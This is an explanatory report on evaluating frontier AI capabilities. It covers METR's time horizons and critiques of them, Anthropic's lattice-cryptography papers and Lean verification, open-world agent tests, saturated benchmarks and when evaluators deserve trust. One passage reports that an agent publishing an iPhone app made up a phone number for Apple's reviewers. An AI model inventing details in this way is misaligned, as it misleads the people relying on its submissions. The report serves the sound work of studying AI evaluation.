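In *General capability*, published in August, Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection that applies to METR's chart and most of its rivals. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale works this way for temperature, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Test results can usually show which of two models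 is better, but not by how much.

On Lewis's account, time horizons show that the apparent size of an advance depends on the unit used to measure it. The best horizon rose by 5.3 hours between the first language models and Opus 4.5, and then by another 6.7 hours with Opus 4.6. If an hour always stood for the same amount of capability, the step between those two models, released less than three months apart, would be bigger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, that step was about 1.2, compared with more than 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Nothing in the data makes a doubling the natural unit of ability, although most people find it more sensible than an hour.

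The same objection applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises. On that curve, improving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and improving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but assign different numbers of units to those improvements. Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. The index and METR's chart both show faster progress from 2024, but if this practice distorts both, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems.

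Nguyen and Fithian partly answer this. They describe the index as harder to interpret than a time horizon, because a time horizon is tied to human working time and the index isn't tied to anything outside the tests. The claim that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months can be true or false without any general scale of capability. Someone deciding whether to give a model three days' work needs to know whether its horizon has reached three days, not whether the last doubling was a bigger step than the one before.

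Lewis's objection is much stronger against claims that progress has become faster. Between the spring of 2024 and March 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about 5 minutes to about an hour. That took them through most of the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. That range can't explain rapid doubling above two hours, but nobody can rule out a similar distortion among longer tasks until many models have attempted them. The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled also depends on the scale, as METR found when it tried alternatives.

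METR concedes a good deal to all three critics in its caveats. The 3.6-month trend applies largely to software tasks, most of the human times are estimates, and there are too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. Faisal quotes Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, as telling MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

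The labour involved is one reason. If three staff each spent an hour scoring every design, and METR collected 20 designs from each of ten models, the scoring would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. A program can mark METR's usual thousand runs with far less human time. A rise from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" also gives only two points on a scale with no fixed distance between its grades. That is too little to show whether progress is steady, sudden or about to level off.

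## Specialists judging AI results on open problems and real projects

Unsolved mathematical problems and software projects that would take a person weeks have no answer key, so specialists need to judge the results. METR had its own staff score the evaluations that models designed for the same reason. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic gave cryptographers a prominent case to judge when it published four papers of results that an internal research version of Claude had found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

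People easily confuse whether a result like this is correct, how much it matters, and what else the model could do.

### An attack too expensive to run

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a high-dimensional grid that is easy to navigate with the right key and very hard without it, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Cryptographers designed it to withstand future quantum computers. Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them efficient. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company.

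One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum attack that exploits this pattern. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Together they contain 541 pages and 132 main theorems, according to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026).

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) · log n). Here n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

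If k stays fixed, the number of operations grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. Ignoring poly(k) and the constants, n^(log2 n) is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^81 for n = 512, whereas 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security from added blocks, which raise k. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from two blocks to four would quadruple the exponent.

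For the smallest versions of both standards, the panel found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits. Older attacks need far less computation, but they are also far from practical. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the number of operations. This probably didn't affect the conclusion, because even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 2^800, the attack would still need more than 2^200 operations.

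### What the computer checked

Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that writing all this out is the hard part for people, because proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps.

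People can therefore verify a proof that none of them could have found or would have time to read. They only need to understand the statement and its definitions, and run the checker. But the statement itself can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checker would reject any proof of this version, but a mistake that made a theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

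Long statements are harder to check. Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but not as good against one that would make it weaker than intended.

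Running the checker can also require the developer's help. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

For the lattice papers, Lean confirmed that the proofs establish the formal statements, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Richard DeMillo objects in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a formally correct proof may not match every published claim, and links to a file on "departures" in Anthropic's repository. He argues that mathematics also depends on people debating and scrutinising proofs. He says that an independent review in the 1980s exposed gaps in a NASA project's formal verification,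 and that the US research agency DARPA then stopped funding such work until the field confronted its limits.

DeMillo's objection is about what the theorems mean. A cryptographer could largely answer it by comparing 132 statements with the papers, which is much less work than checking 541 pages of argument. Similarly, Lean has checked the proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised mathematics, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original papers.

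### What the cryptographers had to judge

A proof of the attack's running time cannot show whether someone will find a more efficient version. The panel expected improvements soon but did not know whether they would make the standards easier to break. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the effect might depend strongly on whether researchers could reduce the resources that extra blocks require. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

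Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that proving one of the underlying problems easier than expected doesn't necessarily break a particular system. Someone has to work out how much computation an attack would take at the sizes people use. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits expected that determining what the result meant for the standards would take weeks or months.

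Within three days, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to them faster. Ryan had advised those already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. This is compatible with NIST's advice, since organisations that delay the move stay on older systems, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

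Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement names no algorithms and contains no technical details. Without them, other cryptographers have to take the agency's word for its assessment. They can look for errors in the panel's reasoning because the panel published a running time, a minimum cost and the reason the standards avoid the attack's main advantage.

### From a result to a model's abilities

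The papers show that Anthropic has a model that can produce new results in a mature research field, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic could have published the same four papers whether the model had solved four of the five problems it tried or four of 200.

The amount of human help matters too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The model worked for about 60 hours, and a human researcher was also involved. The attack took little enough computation to try on fresh keys, a more direct check than anyone can make of the November attack.

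Anthropic reported that the model found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel counted this, along with Anthropic's supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But a failed search is weak evidence if the search was short, so the panel urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Those records would also help evaluators estimate what the model cannot do.

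Other discoveries remain secret. US officials announced on December 2 that AI companies had told them of findings that affect some encryption now in use, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Others have tried to infer the discovery from the algorithms that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to remove. Soghoian also cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had proposed a "first look" at such findings. Under that proposal, independent cryptographers might see an AI company's most important results late or not at all.

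### Mathematics after FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from very difficult math problems with known answers that a program can check. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them in late 2024 but 94% by September 2026. Because models failed so few of these problems, evaluators turned to problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Epoch AI has collected some for which a program can check a proposed solution.

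An unsolved problem has no built-in ceiling, but it makes an awkward test. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training or find it online, so evaluators can't use the problem to test the next frontier model. They can still give it to an older model whose training ended before the solution appeared, if they cut off its internet access. A model's failure to prove a conjecture is also ambiguous, because the conjecture may be false.

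Counting solved problems can also mislead. If one model solves 30 problems from a list of 100 and its successor solves 20 of the remaining 70, the count falls from 30 to 20, even though the successor solved problems that the first model had failed to solve. To compare the two models, evaluators would also need to know that both had similar amounts of computing power.

Checking answers takes a lot of work when models produce them quickly. In the 2026 First Proof challenge, models generated dozens of solutions to research questions, but only a few were correct, and most were wrong in subtle ways. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. One referee spending a week on each would need nearly 14 years to check them all.

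About 45% of those papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena's author found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For instance, one paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper "has a Lean proof" could easily miss the difference.

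### Giving a model a real project

Much valuable work has no theorem to prove. For this kind of work, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving an AI agent a long, messy real project and studying the record of what it did. They use five criteria to identify such an evaluation:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a closed test environment.
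- The project would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- There are few enough tasks for people to inspect each one closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing.
- The assessment relies mainly on close reading of the agent's logs, not on a single score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's project to build a C compiler, even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

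For their own first case, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details.

A pass mark alone would not have shown much of what happened. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers and, without being asked, changed its approach to use fewer tokens. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The $25 is the more relevant figure for anyone worried about agents flooding the store with apps, because a cheaper way of waiting for the review could remove most of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple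 about the result four weeks before publishing it.

One success shows that an agent can do the job, but not how reliably. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. Publication can make this problem worse because groups may report only their successes. If ten groups each try a project on which the agent has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will have a success to report.

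Repeating the test enough times to get a reliable rate can be expensive. The compiler project cost about $20,000, so a hundred runs would cost about $2 million. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. The internet also changes, so an agent that does better a year later may have done so because it found more help online.

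Human intervention helps evaluators find the most an agent can do, since a failure at a login page may have nothing to do with the agent's programming ability. But the more people help, the harder it is to tell what the agent achieved alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording every intervention, reporting costs and releasing the logs.

Those logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore have to sample the logs or use AI to search them, and either way they may miss something important.

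### Learning from tasks that models already solve

Evaluators can also study transcripts from tests that models have already beaten. These show how a model reached an answer, while the score shows only whether it was right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 paper from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, examined whether transcripts of correct answers could predict how a model would do on harder questions.

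The researchers used past models to simulate a saturated benchmark. They treated a question as saturated if the best three models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. Using only the newer models' correct answers to those questions, they tried to predict each model's ability on the rest. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The table gives each method's average squared error, so lower is better.

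| How the researchers predicted ability | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| An AI judge compares two transcripts at a time | 0.26 |
| Simple features, such as length and writing style | 0.86 |
| A numerical representation of the text | 1.01 |
| An AI judge scores each transcript alone | 1.01 |
| Benchmark scores only | About 1.4 |

Comparing transcripts in pairs cut the squared error 5.3-fold, making the typical error about 2.3 times smaller. It was the only method that did significantly better than the benchmark scores. Those scores were easy to beat, however. Every new model had a perfect score on the saturated questions, so the researchers assumed that each was as capable as the average older model, although newer models are usually better.

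The model's written reasoning was especially informative. Removing it made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies don't consistently share this reasoning with outsiders, so the researchers mainly used reasoning models with downloadable weights. An outside tester who gets only a model's final answers would probably learn much less from this method.

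The method did badly when a new kind of model appeared. AI judges working from late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In four of ten earlier and later periods in science and mathematics, comparing transcripts did no better than the benchmark scores. For anyone trying to rule out a harmful ability, underestimating a new kind of model is more dangerous than overestimating it. The researchers could detect the underestimates because they already had results from harder questions, which evaluators won't have for a new model that has saturated every test.

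## When an evaluator's judgement deserves trust

Evaluators and specialists who judge work with no answer key can be wrong without anyone noticing. Psychologists and philosophers studied when to trust such people long before anyone evaluated AI systems.

### Two accounts of expertise

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which observable signs reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

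Nurses in intensive care can meet both conditions, and some recognise infections in newborns before blood tests detect them. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters have no reliable signs to learn from, so experience can give them confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Skill is also often narrower than a job title implies, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but poor at spotting fraud.

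Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens.

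In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that applying these criteria well takes expertise. A polished debater can beat an expert in argument, and only someone who knows a field can tell whether its members rely on one another too much. Levy thinks the criteria help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but don't help much when people have no idea whom to trust.

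### How far evaluators meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, but METR calculates a time horizon from thousands of recorded attempts. The conditions therefore matter most for the judgement calls around a measurement, such as whether a model cheated or whether a better set-up would raise its score.

Evaluators get good feedback on some of their judgements. They can change a model's tools, rerun the tasks and see the result within days. They get almost no feedback on their biggest conclusions. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI to check. The environment is also less regular than a hospital ward, because each new model may fail in ways the last one didn't.

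Fixed formulas can help when the available signs are weak predictors. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in eight, largely because they treat similar cases the same way. METR's fitted curve is consistent in this way too. But a formula works only while conditions stay roughly the same, and within about a year models became too capable for the tasks behind METR's curve.

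Evaluators also meet Goldman's criteria unevenly. METR publishes its methods and answers critics in detail, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic. The field is too young to have established credentials. As for interests, METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access.

An evaluator's track record is good evidence that their measurements can be trusted, since other people can repeat or reanalyse those, but weak evidence that their verdicts on whether a model is safe can be. If one model in 50 is dangerous, an evaluator who approves every model without testing it has about an 82% chance of being right about all of the next ten.

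### Surprise as a reason for doubt

Cotra's January forecast looked much too low within two months, and AI progress surprised other evaluators too. A critic could argue that if evaluators understood AI, they would have predicted its progress, so nobody should rely on what they say about today's models.

Understanding a subject doesn't necessarily mean being able to predict it. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure accurately without knowing what it will be next year. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, as Kahneman and Klein note. An evaluator's skill at measurement can differ from their skill at forecasting by at least as much. An evaluator who doubts a measurement can repeat it the same week, but has to wait until December to learn whether a forecast for December was right.

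Most other groups did no better. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, which shortens that to 16 months.

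Evaluators' surprise at AI progress is a reason to be wary of their judgements when these contain a hidden forecast, such as answers to the Anthropic staff survey's question about the next three months. Readers can't simply adjust such judgements upwards, because forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

### Seeing the newest models

Company staff see new models first. If judging a model properly requires using it, and only staff can use the strongest models, then only staff can judge those models properly.

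Staff have better evidence, but they may not interpret it well or report it fairly. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies can choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

An AI company can also have an interest in both overstating and understating its progress. High estimates may attract investors, while low ones may keep the company below a threshold that would require expensive safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias just by lowering the company's estimates.

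Insiders also disagree, so access alone has not settled these questions. Anthropic's researchers gave different explanations for the company's acceleration, and METR, even with extensive internal data, doubted the company's view that its models were still below its early warning threshold.

METR's weeks at Anthropic also show that companies can share access with outsiders if they choose. It would be easier for companies to record dated predictions of how their unreleased models will score on outside tests. Anyone could check the predictions after release, which would give company staff the kind of track record that Goldman recommends.

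### Using AI every day

Heavy users see a model attempt hundreds of real tasks, which are more varied and less tidy than those in test suites. If wider experience improves judgement, heavy users should know best what AI can do.

Experience brings skill only when people can tell whether they were right. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the AI's code runs, but gets no feedback on how much time it saved. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

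Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without handwashing in between, and so gave them the disease. Heavy users of AI face a milder version of this problem. They mostly give it jobs they expect it to do well, so its successes confirm their opinion, and they learn little about the jobs they never tried. What they learn may also go out of date when the next model arrives.

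Users' impressions are still useful when they concern something the user could see. A report that a model lost track of a large codebase is good evidence of a weakness, and a working program is good evidence of an ability. A user's estimate that AI makes them three times as fast is much weaker evidence, because they didn't also do the same work without AI to compare.

### Judging something more capable than oneself

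Another argument would rule out every human assessor. To judge an answer, a person must know whether it is right, and to know that, they must be able to work it out. AI systems can now work out answers that no person can, so no person can judge those answers.

The second premise is often false, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order would find the first factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Checking that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes one multiplication. Intuition can work this way too. Few people can quickly name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone recognises "sky" as correct. Kahneman and Klein add that chess grandmasters can see why a stronger player's move works once someone leads them through it, even if they could not have found it.

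Levy notes that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than writing one, since the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. Computer-checked proofs require the least expertise to judge, since nobody has to follow the argument.

The argument is stronger when there is no such check. No program can determine whether a research direction is promising or whether a safety argument has overlooked something. Waiting to see how things turn out, as with the eclipse, is a bad way to find out whether a system is dangerous. People could also have two AI systems argue opposite sides, but Levy's warning about polished debaters applies, since a judge who can't follow the substance may reward the system that argues better, even if it is wrong.

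How skilled an evaluator needs to be depends on the question. A competent programmer can confirm that a stronger model's code passes a good set of tests. Deciding whether those tests cover everything that matters takes more skill, and may eventually take more than any person has.

### The supply of people who can write hard tests

Someone also has to think of questions that strong models might get wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe such people as scarce and benchmarks as instruments that wear out. Their economic model treats a benchmark score as the sum of three parts:

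score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

If a benchmark's validity halves, the typical random error in its scores doubles. Validity comes mainly from questions close to the best models' level. As models improve, useful questions get harder, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises at an increasing rate. A good benchmark benefits regulators, customers and researchers who didn't pay for it, so private organisations invest less in it than is best for society.

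According to Esposito and Zhang, writing hard questions requires deep knowledge of a subject, familiarity with how AI fails, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all three, and hiring many people with less expertise doesn't make up for the shortage.

Their evidence comes from more than 1,000 professionals working through micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the idea that such experts are scarce, but micro1 has a commercial interest in that idea, and pay for difficult tasks is only an indirect measure of what a good test question costs.

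The pay differences are also too small to explain METR's costs. Even a 50% premium adds much less than the length of the tasks, since timing a person on a 32-hour task takes 32 times as many paid hours as on a one-hour task. Evaluators can also get some hard tests, such as unsolved mathematical problems, without paying anyone to write them.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and publishing how the benchmark's owners choose questions and who oversees them. Outsiders would then have to trust the procedure because they couldn't inspect the questions.

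### A shared background

Many evaluators worried about catastrophic risks from AI before they started measuring its capabilities. Cotra worked on AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining METR, and Chan had worked at Redwood Research. One critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had spent four to eight years around AI safety. METR's Beth Barnes replied that only two or three employees had come from full-time technical jobs in the field. They were debating whether METR had drawn talent away from other safety work, but the staff's backgrounds are also relevant to possible bias.

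People who expect AI to become dangerous may accept signs of dangerous abilities too easily, and their agreement with one another may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of reporting an acceleration when there is one and a 20% chance when there isn't. If a reader starts at 50%, one such report raises the probability of a real acceleration to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%. If the second evaluator simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. If the second evaluator repeats the first in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, the second report raises it to about 86%.

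Goldman used the same reasoning to argue that a blind follower's agreement adds no evidence. Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence by choosing carefully whom to follow. An evaluator who adopts METR's figures after examining its methods provides some evidence that the methods are sound, though much less than a separate measurement would.

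The best reply to the charge that METR is biased is that it has published results that don't fit that charge. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed developers down, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Outsiders have also reanalysed its data.

This defends METR's results better than it defends its choice of questions. Evaluators who worry most about losing control of AI will naturally study automated research before, say, the quality of AI medical advice, and accurate findings about the first can't make up for missing findings about the second. Teams could also use a premortem, a method Kahneman and Klein recommend. Before committing to a conclusion, everyone imagines that it has proved disastrously wrong and spends two minutes writing down why. People may then raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

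### Whether measurement still changes decisions

Other critics accept the measurements but doubt that they do much good. For several years, a popular plan in AI safety was for evaluators to measure dangerous abilities, and for companies and governments to promise in advance to slow down or add protections once models had them. Its critics say that no company or government made such a promise and kept it, and that evaluators still have no clear tests for when the promises should take effect.

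One critic, who wrote a task for METR's suite, thinks the time-horizon chart has probably increased the danger. In January 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work and called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. The critic compares the chart to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, which chipmakers came to treat as a schedule they had to keep. The critic also thinks ordinary people gain less from the chart, because many already use AI and have a fair idea of what it can do.

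METR can't have caused most of the trend by publishing its chart in March 2025, because the trend was already six years old by then. The chart may have encouraged investment since, but the examples don't show how much.

Evaluations have also affected some decisions. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity abilities after the model passed three tests, and Anthropic's August risk report addressed a question that METR had said the previous report neglected. These changes are smaller than those promised in the original plan. Supporters of METR's approach add that independent experts will be ready to advise governments if political interest in AI risk grows. This argument is reasonable, but hard to test before that interest grows.

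The criticism is strongest against general measurements that nobody has tied to a decision. The critic prefers evaluations that imply what a developer should do, such as tests of whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning. But a measurement's usefulness is separate from its accuracy. Investors may have drawn the wrong lesson from METR's chart, but that isn't evidence that the chart is wrong.

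### Five groups compared

Speed also matters, because a sound judgement may arrive after the model has been replaced. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters are much faster, but researchers still need to find out how well they do on less conventional questions.

The table gives a rough comparison of how well each group can judge frontier models. Individuals within each group vary a great deal.

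| | Skill | Access | Independence | Speed | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluators | Strong on test design and spotting cheating, weaker in specialist subjects | By invitation, sometimes including internal data | Moderate, since they need companies' consent | One to two weeks for a standard test, months for a whole company | Good on long-run trends, weaker on single models and forecasts |
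| Company staff | Strong, especially on their own research | Best | Low | Fastest, often during training | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Domain specialists | Best at judging results in their own field | Often only the finished result | Usually high, unless the company selects or pays them | Days to months | Often long in their field, short on judging AI |
| Forecasters | Strong on probabilities, with little direct testing | Mostly public information | Usually high | Weeks for a human team, much less for AI | Good on ordinary questions, often too low on AI progress |
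| Heavy users | Good at judging whether output suits their work, poor at estimating time saved | Mostly released models | Varies, and lowest for company employees | Immediate | Wrong about the direction of AI's effect in METR's 2025 trial |
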